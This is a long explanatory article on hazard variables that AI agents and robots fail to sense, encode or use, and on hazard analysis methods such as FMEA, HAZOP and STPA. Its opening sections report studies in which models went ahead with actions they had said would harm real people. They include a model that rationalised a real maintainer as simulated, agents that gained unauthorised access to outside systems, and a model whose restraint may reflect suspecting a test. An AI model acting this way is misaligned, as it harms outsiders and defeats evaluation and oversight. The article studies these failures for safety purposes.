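Six of the seven models in this comparison often went ahead with actions that, when asked, they said would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Depending on the model, the written reasoning considered harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs where the model went ahead. In many of the runs where the reasoning didn't consider harm, the model could presumably have answered a question about it correctly, but nothing in the task prompted it to consider harm.

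The hazard variable here is whether the maintainer was a real outsider. The model received this information and could report it, so the variable was sensed and encoded, but the model's action did not depend on it. A direct prohibition had much more effect than the facts did. When the researchers also added a section to the notes telling the model not to act against the maintainer, it acted against the maintainer in only 3 of 25 replays. But a developer can write such a prohibition only after thinking of the action.

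The variable may instead have taken the wrong value during the task. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. All the invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favoured carrying on, and the model called the maintainer simulated more often as the task continued. The researchers describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by training that rewards finishing tasks. They also suggest that safety training may transfer less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They had no details of the training, so their evidence for either cause is indirect. Their analysis also covers only cybersecurity challenges and relies heavily on what the models wrote about themselves.

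Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that never went ahead. It more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested, so its restraint may not carry over to ordinary use. A separate evaluation compared the models' reasons for stopping in 100 simulated scenarios. Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that the action was harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, which carried the action through in 60% of runs, mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. A model that stops for that reason has little reason to stop once the obstacles are gone.

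### Where the judgement sits inside the model

Researchers have looked for information about harm directly in a model's features, because the model's answers and actions don't establish whether that information is still there when it chooses an action. They search for directions, which are patterns of change across the features that correspond to a particular idea, and then shift the features along a direction to see how the model's behavior changes.

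*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models represent harmfulness and refusal internally as two distinct directions. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction made it interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without reversing its judgement about harm. A model can therefore refuse a request that it internally treats as harmless. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together, which would be unnecessary if training had already done so.

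Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, studied the same separation in agents that choose between software tools. They gave three open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters a task, a set of facts and some candidate actions. One action was possible but broke the rules of the scenario, for example because someone had not given consent. The researchers asked each model either to judge that action as "allow" or "block" or to choose what to do next. Qwen correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives in 16 of 60 test scenarios, Mistral did so in 35, and Gemma did so in all 60.

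The information was still present when the models chose. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on features from the judging task and applied it unchanged to features from the choosing task. The probe separated permitted from forbidden actions with an AUROC of 75.6% to 87.5%, although these figures come from each model's best layer, picked after the fact.

They then found the direction that most effectively moved each model's judgement towards "block", and shifted the features along it while the model was choosing. This had only 1.0% to 3.6% of the effect of shifting them along a direction derived from the choice itself. Strengthening the internal judgement also made almost no difference to the later choice when the two followed each other in a single text.

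Adding the word "block" to the prompt did shift all three models' preferences strongly. This fits the replays with Mythos 5, where an explicit prohibition worked better than facts from which the model could have inferred the danger. However, Chen and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the candidate actions and did not let the models carry them out.

Guard models can have the same weakness, even though their only function is to judge. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) examined open guard models that read the record of an agent's actions and classify it as safe or harmful. On pairs of records that differed only in the formal description of the tool the agent had used, the guards did no better than chance. Yet a linear probe could read both harmful content and unsafe tool use from the internal features. Across six benchmarks, probes had an average macro-F1,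 a measure of accuracy that counts each class equally, of 80.7, compared with 62.3 for the best open guard.

Jiao and Anderson also found that the two kinds of harm lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so neither is a reliable proxy for the other. A model that represents harmful requests well may therefore represent some other kind of danger poorly. All of these studies concern text, and mostly harms that people had already labelled or rules stated in the prompt. They suggest that a pretrained agent often represents the relevant variable but fails to use it. They don't show whether a robot's features represent a thin film of water.

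### What pretraining cannot supply

Pretraining can give the hospital robot the concept of a wet floor, but the robot needs its sensors or some other source to learn that this particular floor is wet. The concept still helps, because the robot can allow for the possibility that a floor is wet and slow down near people when it cannot tell. It can also use indirect evidence, such as a mop bucket by the wall or a cleaning schedule. Here too, though, the robot may fail to use what it knows.

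Language agents likewise depend on their context, the text and tool results they have to work with. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, separate from the one at the UK institute, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the evaluations and the connection was live. The instructions therefore lacked the fact that distinguished a real intrusion from a harmless exercise. The models may have met signs of the live connection, but they could not have learned from pretraining data how those evaluations were set up.

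Pretraining is also limited to what people have recorded. A model can work out some new hazards from familiar principles, as GPT-5 did when it proposed the object in the drawer gap. It is less able to do so when the danger depends on a fact nobody knows yet. Suppose the hospital switches to a disinfectant that reacts with one brand of floor coating and leaves an invisible, slippery film. The robot's model may contain plenty about disinfectants and slippery floors, but nothing that connects this product with this coating. The hospital would probably discover the hazard only when a person or a robot slipped.

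## How do engineers list hazards in advance?

Someone has to think of wet floors before developers can check whether the hospital robot represents wetness. Before a system goes into use, safety engineers search for the ways it could cause harm, using structured methods known as hazard analysis. These methods differ mainly in where the analyst starts. Some start from the parts of the machine, others from the quantities it should control, the situations it will meet, or the harm to be avoided.

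### Failing parts and wrong quantities

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes a description of the design, divides it into components, and writes down how each could fail, what could cause the failure and how it would affect the whole system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver about an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not react. One row of the paper's table covers the switch from automatic to manual braking. The failure is that the manual brake does not engage, the cause is a software defect, and the effect is a possible crash. The analyst also scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and detectability, and multiplies the scores to rank the failures. The manual brake failure scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80.

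For the hospital robot, an FMEA would list failures such as a worn brake, a jammed wheel or a dirty camera lens. But a wet floor is a hazard even when every part of the robot works, so a table of component failures has no obvious row for it.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the quantities that the system should control. Chemical engineers were using it by the 1960s, and it now has an international standard, IEC 61882. The team takes a description of how the system should work and combines each quantity with guide words such as "more", "less", "early", "late" and "other than". Each combination describes a deviation, and the team looks for its causes and consequences. For the robot, combining "less" with "deceleration" describes a robot that slows down less than it should, and a wet floor is one of the first causes the team would think of.

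HAZOP is weaker when the intended design is itself dangerous. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* that HAZOP treats accidents as the result of deviations from the design, so it does not help analysts find flaws in the design. If the designers told the robot to brake 1 m from a person, a robot that does so has not deviated, even if 1 m is too close to be safe. A learned policy is harder still to analyse because nobody chose the distance at which it brakes, so the team has no intended value for judging whether it brakes "late".

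### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers have a standard for hazards that arise when everything works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers unreasonable risks from an inadequate specification or inadequate performance. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults. The 2022 standard's examples include a system that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly and one that copes badly with varied environmental conditions. ISO notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

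Developers start from a specification of what the vehicle should do and a description of its design. They identify the hazards, then look for weaknesses in the system and the circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour, called triggering conditions. The standard applies only to road vehicles, but the same reasoning works for the hospital robot. The robot's weakness is that it always brakes at the same distance, and the triggering condition is water on the floor.

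The standard also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The hospital robot provides an example of each combination.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person ahead on a dry floor | A person ahead on a wet floor, once an analyst has listed it |
| Unknown | A new wall colour that nobody has considered | An invisible slippery film that nobody has considered |

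ISO's draft standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) calls known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and unknown ones Area 3. Developers can test the vehicle directly in Area 2 scenarios, but they can only estimate the remaining risk from Area 3. The final standard has separate chapters on estimating that risk and on monitoring vehicles after release, when unlisted scenarios may turn up.

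Developers can use this classification to keep track of scenarios, but they still need a method for coming up with them. An appendix to the draft explains how to use STPA for this.

### Working backwards from harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm people want to avoid and works backwards to the decisions that could cause it. Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps.

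In the first step, the analyst asks everyone with a stake in the system which losses they could not accept. For the hospital robot, these might be injury to a person, damage to medicines and failure to deliver them. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten, each of them describing a state of the whole system. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it leaves open what the danger is. Two hazards for the robot are:

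- H-1: The robot cannot stop before it reaches a person.
- H-2: The medicines are outside their permitted temperature range.

Engineers reverse a hazard to get a safety constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the robot must always be able to stop before it reaches a person, which is more demanding than a rule to brake at 1 m.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. The robot's driving software sends commands to the wheels and brakes, and receives camera images, laser distances and wheel speeds. A dispatch system one level up assigns deliveries, and the staff above it run the dispatch system. The hospital's cleaners decide when the floor gets wet, but nothing connects them to the dispatch system or the robot. An analyst can notice that gap in the diagram before thinking about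 encoders.

In the third step, the analyst goes through each command and considers four ways in which it could cause a hazard. For the command to brake, the results might look like this:

| How the command could cause a hazard | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The software does not brake when a person is in the robot's path |
| The controller gives it | The software stops the robot in a fire exit during an evacuation |
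| The timing or order is wrong | The software starts to brake 1 m from a person, at 1.5 m/s on a wet floor |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The software releases the brake while the robot is still rolling towards a person |

Every unsafe control action has to lead to a hazard on the list. Blocking the fire exit matches neither H-1 nor H-2, which suggests that the list is incomplete, so the analyst adds a third hazard in which the robot blocks an escape route.

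To fill in the third row, the analyst must work out when braking is too late. That depends on the robot's speed and how quickly it can slow down, which depends on the load, the slope, the tyres and the floor. This leads the analyst to consider friction, but they still have to know that hospital floors are sometimes wet.

Leveson and Thomas say the description of an unsafe control action must state the real conditions, not what the controller believes about them. For example, the table can include "on a wet floor", but "when the software thinks the floor is dry" is a possible explanation for the action, so it goes in the fourth step.

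That step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. The explanation often involves the controller's process model, which Thomas (2024) describes as the beliefs that a controller forms from feedback and other information. The controller then chooses its actions according to these beliefs. One scenario for the robot is:

> The robot approaches a person at 1.5 m/s on a wet floor. The software brakes too late because it treats the floor as dry. The robot needs 1.88 m to stop but has only 1 m, so it hits the person.

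To finish the scenario, the analyst still has to explain why the belief is wrong. Several of the general causes that Leveson and Thomas list correspond to the three ways a hazard variable can be missing.

| Cause in STPA | In the hospital robot | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|
| The necessary feedback does not exist | No sensor responds to water on the floor | Unsensed |
| The controller receives correct feedback but ignores it | The camera records the shine, but the encoder drops it | Unencoded |
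| The rule for choosing actions is inadequate | The features register the shine, but the braking rule gives it no weight | Unused |

One reason they give for a controller ignoring correct feedback is that it is "missing a process model with the necessary conditions to update", which is a good description of an unencoded hazard.

Strictly speaking, a robot with no variable for wetness has no belief about whether the floor is dry. Describing the scenario as a false belief is still useful because it makes the robot's hidden assumption explicit, so someone can object to it.

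Analysts also write scenarios in which the controller gives the right command but the machine does not respond as expected. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, an aircraft's brake controller commands braking on landing, but the plane does not slow down because its wheels skim over a wet runway. An analyst who did not think of wet floors in the third step may think of them while writing these scenarios.

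### What the controller needs to know

An STPA also produces a list of the variables that a controller needs. Leveson and Thomas derive them from the controller's responsibilities. For example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes when the wheels skid. It therefore needs to know whether the aircraft is skidding, and wheel speeds and motion sensors can provide that information. An analyst can do the same for each of the robot's responsibilities and then compare the results with what the robot's features contain. If N is the set of variables that the robot needs and H is the set that its features hold, the possible gaps are

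N \ H

which means everything in N that is not in H.

If engineers wrote the controller by hand, they can find H by reading the code. For example, someone who had listed what Uber's test car needed to know about pedestrians could have checked whether the software assigned a goal to a person away from a crosswalk.

A learned controller has no such code to read. Its representation may be a list of 512 numbers, and a developer can print them all without learning whether any relates to water. Information about wetness might be spread over many features, and a single feature might respond to shine, lamps and glass doors alike. The features might also carry only a little information about wetness, so neither "present" nor "absent" would be quite accurate. Or they might respond only to the cleaners' yellow signs, and this would look like knowledge of wet floors.

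The training records can at least suggest where to look first, because they show which variables never varied or had no effect on the objective. For the hospital robot, the comparison might begin like this:

| Variable the robot needs | Possible feedback | What the training records suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest person | Laser scanner | Probably present, because it varied and braking depended on it |
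| Weight of the load | Motor current | Uncertain, because it varied but nearly all loads were light |
| Wetness of the floor | Camera, cleaning schedule | Probably missing, because every floor was dry |
| Temperature of the vaccines | Thermometer | Probably missing, because it did not affect the reward |

These are only guesses, so developers have to test the trained representation itself, for example with probes. The table lists variables to test and an order for testing them.

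The set N also depends on the robot's design and where it is used. If the robot drove slowly enough to stop within 1 m on any floor, N would no longer need to include wetness. If the hospital starts using the robot on a ramp, N must include the slope, even though the robot's representation hasn't changed.

### How much do the methods miss?

The comparison can reveal only gaps in variables that the analyst has listed. Leveson and Thomas write that, in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the others found and many more. They also describe the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete", which is a claim about categories. Every case of late braking falls under the third type, but the type doesn't specify which circumstances make braking late, so an analyst could fill in all four rows for every command and still not think of floor wax.

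The first claim does not hold for the collision avoidance system that Sulaman and colleagues studied. One analyst applied STPA and found 22 hazards. Another applied FMEA to the same system, without seeing the first set of results, and found 21. Some of the STPA hazards were broader, and two of them each corresponded to two in the FMEA. After merging those, there were 30 different hazards:

| Found by | Hazards |
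|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |

The hazards that only FMEA found included the failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. Neither analysis found any hazard due to human error, which Sulaman and colleagues attribute to how little the driver interacts with the system.

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough idea of how much both of them missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The FMEA found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half of them. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, then its own 19 hazards, after merging, imply a total of

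22 × 19 / 11 = 38

Together, the analysts found 30 hazards, so both would have missed about 8 more. The calculation assumes that the hazards one analyst misses are no harder than average for the other to find. In practice, some hazards are hard for anyone to find, so the true number missed is probably higher.

The effect of each method is also hard to separate from the effect of the analyst who used it. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had about five in research. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts who start from the same information are likely to get different results. Some of the 19 hazards that appeared on only one list might have appeared on both if the same person had written both lists.

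Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, reduced this problem by rotating the methods among three groups of seven students. The students analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings, and wrote safety requirements for it. Each group used a different method on each system. The third method was fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident or failure and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it.

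| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements and the widest range of them, but took the longest. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of everything the students reported, not of a complete list. A requirement that no group thought of would not affect any of the figures. The students had little experience of safety analysis, so professionals might do better with all three methods.

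Heikkilä and colleagues compared HAZOP and STPA on a fleet of autonomous vehicles that carry shipping containers among trucks and people on foot. Separate teams spent about the same time on each method and found mostly similar scenarios, although they had exchanged some ideas at the start. Both methods worked well for late or out-of-order commands. STPA was better suited to cases like the hospital robot's, where the system works as designed but the conditions make that dangerous. The study gives no counts, so it does not show how many hazards either team missed.

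These results support using more than one method. Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, discusses such combinations for automatic emergency brakes. Teikari's 2014 review of methods for nuclear plant control systems reported that STPA had found faults in some systems that older methods had missed. The collision avoidance study shows that older methods can also find faults that STPA misses.

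Even with several methods, analysts have no dependable way to tell when they have finished. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant complained that FMEA and fault trees have no reliable self-check, so the people using them don't know whether the result is adequate. Reviewers of an STPA can at least check that every command has an entry for each of the four types, but the loss scenarios are more open-ended. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for these scenarios, to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps.

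### Hazard analysis for frontier AI

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, but these do not describe any systematic method for identifying hazards, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). The frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. Mylius proposes adding STPA, with the same four steps. The controllers in the diagram would include staff, teams and monitoring programs as well as the AI agents, because harm can come from how they interact even if each one works as intended.

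Mylius recommends a small trial first. One or two people would choose a single threat, interview staff who know the system well, carry out the analysis, and compare the results with the hazards already on the company's list. Someone with a background in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. The company would record staff time and any new scenarios to judge whether the method was worth the time. As a precedent, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They identified defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That trial concerned the reliability of Google's services, so it is better evidence about the staff time required than about dangerous AI behaviour.

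Critics may object that STPA is slow, or that it depends on judgement rather than measured probabilities. Mylius replies that a company can focus on its most serious losses, and that expert judgement may be the best guide to events with no precedent. But even a narrow analysis needs a detailed control structure, and building one requires help from people who know the system.

The proposal also deals with the system around the model and leaves the model's internal workings to a separate field of research. An STPA of this kind could show that an agent needs to know whether a target computer belongs to a real company, but not whether the agent's features hold that information or whether the agent would act on it.

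### Language models as analysts

Mylius argues that a systematic method makes it more practical to give some of the work to language models, because it breaks the analysis into small tasks with written results. People can then trace each conclusion back to the hazard and the command behind it. Mylius also cites other researchers' warning that safety arguments written by language models should count as experimental until there is evidence they are valid, but expects reasoning models to become more reliable.

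Some evidence suggests that language models can propose real hazards. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the two household hazards that GPT-5 proposed led robots to cause accidents. But the researchers had screened its suggestions, and they did not measure how many hazards it missed. Engineers can mistake a long, plausible list of hazards for a complete one.

A more informative test would use a system that has had an accident. The language model would receive the design from before the accident, and researchers would check whether its analysis included the cause. The accident would have to be more recent than the model's training data, or the model might repeat the cause from that data instead of finding it by analysis. Leveson and Thomas say that in tests of this kind, human analysts who had not been told about the accident found the cause with STPA but not with other methods.

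### Blind spots that analysts share with designers

A serious objection to all these methods is that the analysts often come from the same company as the designers, or at least the same profession, and may overlook the same hazards. The fish-counting estimate would not reveal these shared omissions. If two analysts each found the same 22 hazards and both missed wet floors, the estimated total would still be 22.

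The objection is weaker for hazards that are missing only from the training data. The hospital robot's designers knew about wet floors but collected no data on them because nobody asked what the robot would need to know. A hazard analysis requires someone to ask that question, so it is most useful when people know about a hazard that the data omits.

Sometimes people other than the designers know about a hazard. The cleaners know which corridors they mop at night and how often they run out of yellow signs. A nurse may know that patients in one ward tend to step out of their rooms without looking. Leveson and Thomas begin by asking all the stakeholders what they want to protect, and that is a natural time to include these people. Management also has to take their answers seriously. Uber's operators knew about jaywalkers, but the test car's software still made no allowance for them.

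Some hazards, such as the invisible film left by the new disinfectant, are unknown to everyone at first, so no analyst would list them. But an analyst who starts from "the robot cannot stop before it reaches a person" can list low friction from any cause. This is one reason Leveson and Thomas advise against mentioning specific causes when defining a hazard. If the list of needed variables contains "wetness", the developers may train the robot to look for shine, and it will miss the film. Listing "friction" instead gives them a reason to make the robot measure its grip, for example by briefly testing its brakes in an empty part of the corridor. That test could reveal the film even if nobody knew what had caused it.

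## How can a representation be tested for a named hazard?

Once an analyst has put a variable such as friction on the list, developers can check whether the robot's representation contains it. They need recordings of safe and dangerous situations, with a label for each moment. They can then test whether the robot's features, predictions and actions each distinguish safe moments from dangerous ones.

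Kim and colleagues developed tests of this kind for the robot arm that heated wax and poured rice. With only a colour camera, the robot usually let the wax overheat and often failed to predict spills. The tests use recordings to check for such gaps in the representation, so developers can run them before relying on the filter.

For the wax, a moment was labeled unsafe if the wax's brightness in the thermal camera's image corresponded to more than 72 °C. For the rice, a moment was labeled unsafe once more than five grains had visibly spilled.

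### How much do the features reveal?

Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, to predict the label from the encoder's features. They used the probe to estimate the mutual information between the observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after it. The remaining uncertainty is hard to calculate because it depends on the true probability of danger for every possible image. The probe gives its own estimate of that probability. Its cross-entropy is the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the label that turned out to be correct. No predictor can have a lower cross-entropy on average than one that uses the true probabilities, and the cross-entropy of that ideal predictor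 is H(Y | X). Therefore

I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − (cross-entropy of the probe)

Suppose half of the hospital's floors are wet, so that H(Y) is 1 bit. A probe identifies 80% of the floors correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. Its cross-entropy is

0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.72

so the features carry at least 0.28 bits about wetness. If the probe were right equally often but always gave its answer a probability of 99%, its cross-entropy would be 1.34 bits. The bound would then be −0.34, which is useless because mutual information is never negative. Kim and colleagues therefore adjusted the probe's confidence on a separate set of recordings before they calculated the bound.

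They divided the result by H(Y), so 0 means the probe found no information and 1 means it removed all uncertainty. The table compares this score with ordinary accuracy and with balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe moments.

| Task | Features from | Normalised information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wax | Colour camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
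| Wax | Thermal camera | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax | Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice | Colour camera | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice | Touch sensor | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice | Both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

Accuracy can be high simply because most moments are safe, so the colour camera's 0.870 may make it look better at detecting overheated wax than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 150 of 1,000 images show overheated wax. A probe that always answers "safe" has an accuracy of 0.85. A probe that recognises just 42 of the 150 dangerous images and 828 of the 850 safe ones has an accuracy of 0.870 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.63. A probe could therefore get scores like the camera's while missing most of the dangerous images.

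In the rice task, the colour camera scored 0.962 even though it could not show whether the bottle was full, because the label was only whether rice had already spilled. The touch sensor scored only 0.221, but adding it made the spill predictions reliable. A developer who ranked the sensors by this test would have discarded the touch sensor. When a probe is used to test for a hazard, its label has to be the hazard variable itself, which in this task was whether the bottle was full.

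### What can a probe score hide?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that a low score may mean either that the variable is absent or that the probe is too simple to find it. Suppose one of the robot's features is unusually high on some wet floors and unusually low on others. A linear probe has a single threshold for that feature, so it would miss many wet floors that a small neural network could identify. For this reason, *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model has trained on test questions, treats a negative result as weak evidence of absence. Such a result shows only that a linear probe cannot find the property at that point in the network.

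A more powerful probe has the opposite problem, because it can learn to work out the answer itself. Researchers check for this by also training the probe on a control task with random labels. If it does nearly as well there, its score depends more on its own capacity to learn than on what the network has encoded. Accuracy may not be sensitive enough for this comparison. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case in which probes scored 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control. The number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help separated the two far more clearly, at 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control.

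If all the wet floors in the recorded test data are in one corridor, a probe can also score well by recognising that corridor rather than the water. Developers can guard against this by fitting the probe on some corridors and testing it on others, with wet and dry floors in each.

Kim and colleagues had only 40 recordings for the wax probe. They used 80% to train it, 10% to adjust its confidence and 10% to test it, so the wax scores in the table come from four recordings. Each recording contains many images, but successive images of the same pan are very similar. The difference between 0.221 and 0.801 is large enough to take seriously, though a difference of a few hundredths would not be.

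A low score also doesn't show whether the sensors missed the hazard or the encoder failed to represent it. Kim and colleagues present their measure as a property of the observation, but they calculate it from the encoder's features, so the encoder may have dropped information that the camera recorded. Training a second encoder on the same images and the safety labels can help distinguish these cases. If the second encoder captures the hazard, the information was in the images. If it doesn't, the sensors may have missed the hazard, or the second encoder may have had too little data.

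### Can the world model predict the danger?

A filter that looks ahead depends on the world model's predictions, so Kim and colleagues also tested these directly. They gave each world model three time steps from a recording it had not trained on, along with the actions the robot took next. The model predicted the next 16 steps without further observations. A classifier labeled the predicted states as safe or unsafe, and Kim and colleagues compared these labels with what had happened.

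| World model | Safe, predicted safe | Unsafe, predicted safe | Safe, predicted unsafe | Unsafe, predicted unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 75.1% | 1.8% | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| Wax, with thermal camera | 89.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Rice, colour camera | 75.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 23.2% |
| Rice, with touch sensor | 75.2% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 23.3% |

The camera-only model's typical mistake with the wax was a false alarm. In one recording, the arm lifted the pan off the hotplate, and the model still predicted that the wax would overheat. This helps explain the failures on the real robot. The camera-only filter often intervened before the wax reached 72 °C, but the action it chose usually left the pan where it was. If a world model predicts overheating whether or not the arm lifts the pan, its predictions give the filter no basis for choosing to lift the pan.

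With the rice, the two models' totals are almost identical, although one of them badly underestimated spills on the real robot. The difference appears only in the cases where the models disagreed, in which the model with the touch sensor was right about 75% of the time and the camera-only model about 25%. Most of the test cases were probably easy ones, such as bottles that stayed upright or had already spilled. The real-robot test was more revealing because it covered only full bottles and the movements that led to a spill.

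Kim and colleagues also built a simulation in which they knew the hazard variable exactly. A vehicle starts on a hotplate and must leave before its heat passes a limit. In the colour images, an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it has left the plate. The filter with thermal images moved the vehicle off in time, but the camera-only filter kept it on the plate, where it overheated without showing any damage in the images.

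These two world models had similar scores on the prediction test, with F1 values of 0.927 and 0.967. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure. The probe's normalised information differed much more, at 0.182 for the colour images and 0.903 for both kinds. In the rice task, the prediction test gave a useful clue and the probe gave none, so developers have reason to run both.

### How often do safe and dangerous situations share a cell?

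A probe measures how much the features reveal about a hazard, but not how many safe actions a filter would have to refuse because of what the features leave out. Mootz and colleagues devised a measure of the latter, called the overlap. It requires recorded transitions, each consisting of a situation, an action and a label for whether the outcome was safe.

Two situations rarely have exactly the same features, so the method groups similar ones. It divides the features into clusters and the actions into bins, and each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazardous transition. For the hospital robot, 100 recorded transitions might fall into four cells:

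| Cell | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Person 3 m ahead, robot brakes | 40 | 0 |
| Person 1 m ahead, robot brakes | 27 | 3 |
| Nobody ahead, robot drives on | 20 | 0 |
| Corner, robot turns | 9 | 1 |

There are 96 safe transitions, and 36 of them are in a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is

(27 + 9) / 96 = 37.5%

To accept none of the recorded hazards, a filter that makes one decision for each cell must refuse every cell that contains one, along with all the safe transitions in those cells. The two cells that contain recorded hazards hold 37.5% of the safe transitions, so this overlap is the smallest share that such a filter can refuse. The same argument works for any number of cells.

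Suppose a new encoder separates wet floors from dry ones, and the three hazards in the second row all happened on wet floors. That row then splits into one cell with 27 safe transitions and another with the 3 hazards. Only the corner still mixes safe and hazardous transitions, so the overlap falls to 9/96, or 9.4%.

In the maze with the movable block, Mootz and colleagues divided the features into 100 clusters and the actions into 9 bins. The overlap was 96–97% for the world model's features and 44–46% for the encoder trained on safety labels. These figures depend on the size of the cells. With 50 clusters, the overlap was higher for both encoders, and with 200 it fell to 84–86% for the world model and 37% for the safety encoder. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, even a poor one. The measure is therefore useful for comparing encoders on the same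 data with the same number of cells, but one encoder's overlap means little by itself.

The overlap corresponds to a cruder filter than anyone would use. A trained classifier uses the features themselves, so it can make different decisions within a cell, and developers normally tolerate a small rate of misses. On the world model's features, a classifier that accepted about 2% of hazards refused 30% of safe actions, far fewer than the overlap would suggest. One wrong label can also change how a whole cell is counted.

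### Changing only the hazard

None of these measurements shows whether the agent uses the variable when it acts. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language models encode some properties of a text that they don't need for the task, so a probe can find a variable that doesn't influence the output.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in four robot-arm policies. In simulation, the policies succeeded at 98% to 100% of ordinary tasks, such as picking up the tomato sauce from among several objects. The researchers then kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name another object within reach. The robot still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Probes on two of the policies identified the newly requested object almost perfectly. Each training scene had probably appeared with only one target, so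 the policies could choose the right object from the scene alone.

The probes' task in that experiment was easy because they used the features of the instruction's words, which include the object's name. To find out whether a braking rule can use wetness, a developer should probe the features that the rule takes as input.

One way to test whether a model uses a variable is to remove it from the features. In amnesic probing, which *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* also describes, researchers delete the directions in the features from which a probe reads a property, then measure how the model's behaviour changes. For comparison, they delete the same number of random directions. The researchers who introduced the method found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the property mattered to the task.

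A simpler way is to change the hazard in the world and leave everything else alone. Developers could have the hospital robot approach a dummy on a dry floor, wet the floor, and repeat the approach under the same lights. They would then compare the two runs at each stage:

| Camera images | Features | Braking | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | Unsensed |
| Different | Same | Same | Unencoded |
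| Different | Different | Same | Unused |
| Different | Different | Earlier on the wet floor | None found |

Two runs on the same dry floor will also differ slightly, so developers need several repeats to know how large a difference is meaningful. In the maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues compared the distance between the two scenes of a pair with the typical distance between scenes from different pairs. In the world model's features, the distance within a pair was about a hundred-thousandth as large, so moving the block had almost no effect on them. In the safety encoder's features, it was 88% as large.

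The maze also shows why the test should isolate the named hazard. The filter on the world model's features accepted only 1.8% of all hazards, close to its target of 2%, but most hazards involved the walls. It accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused.

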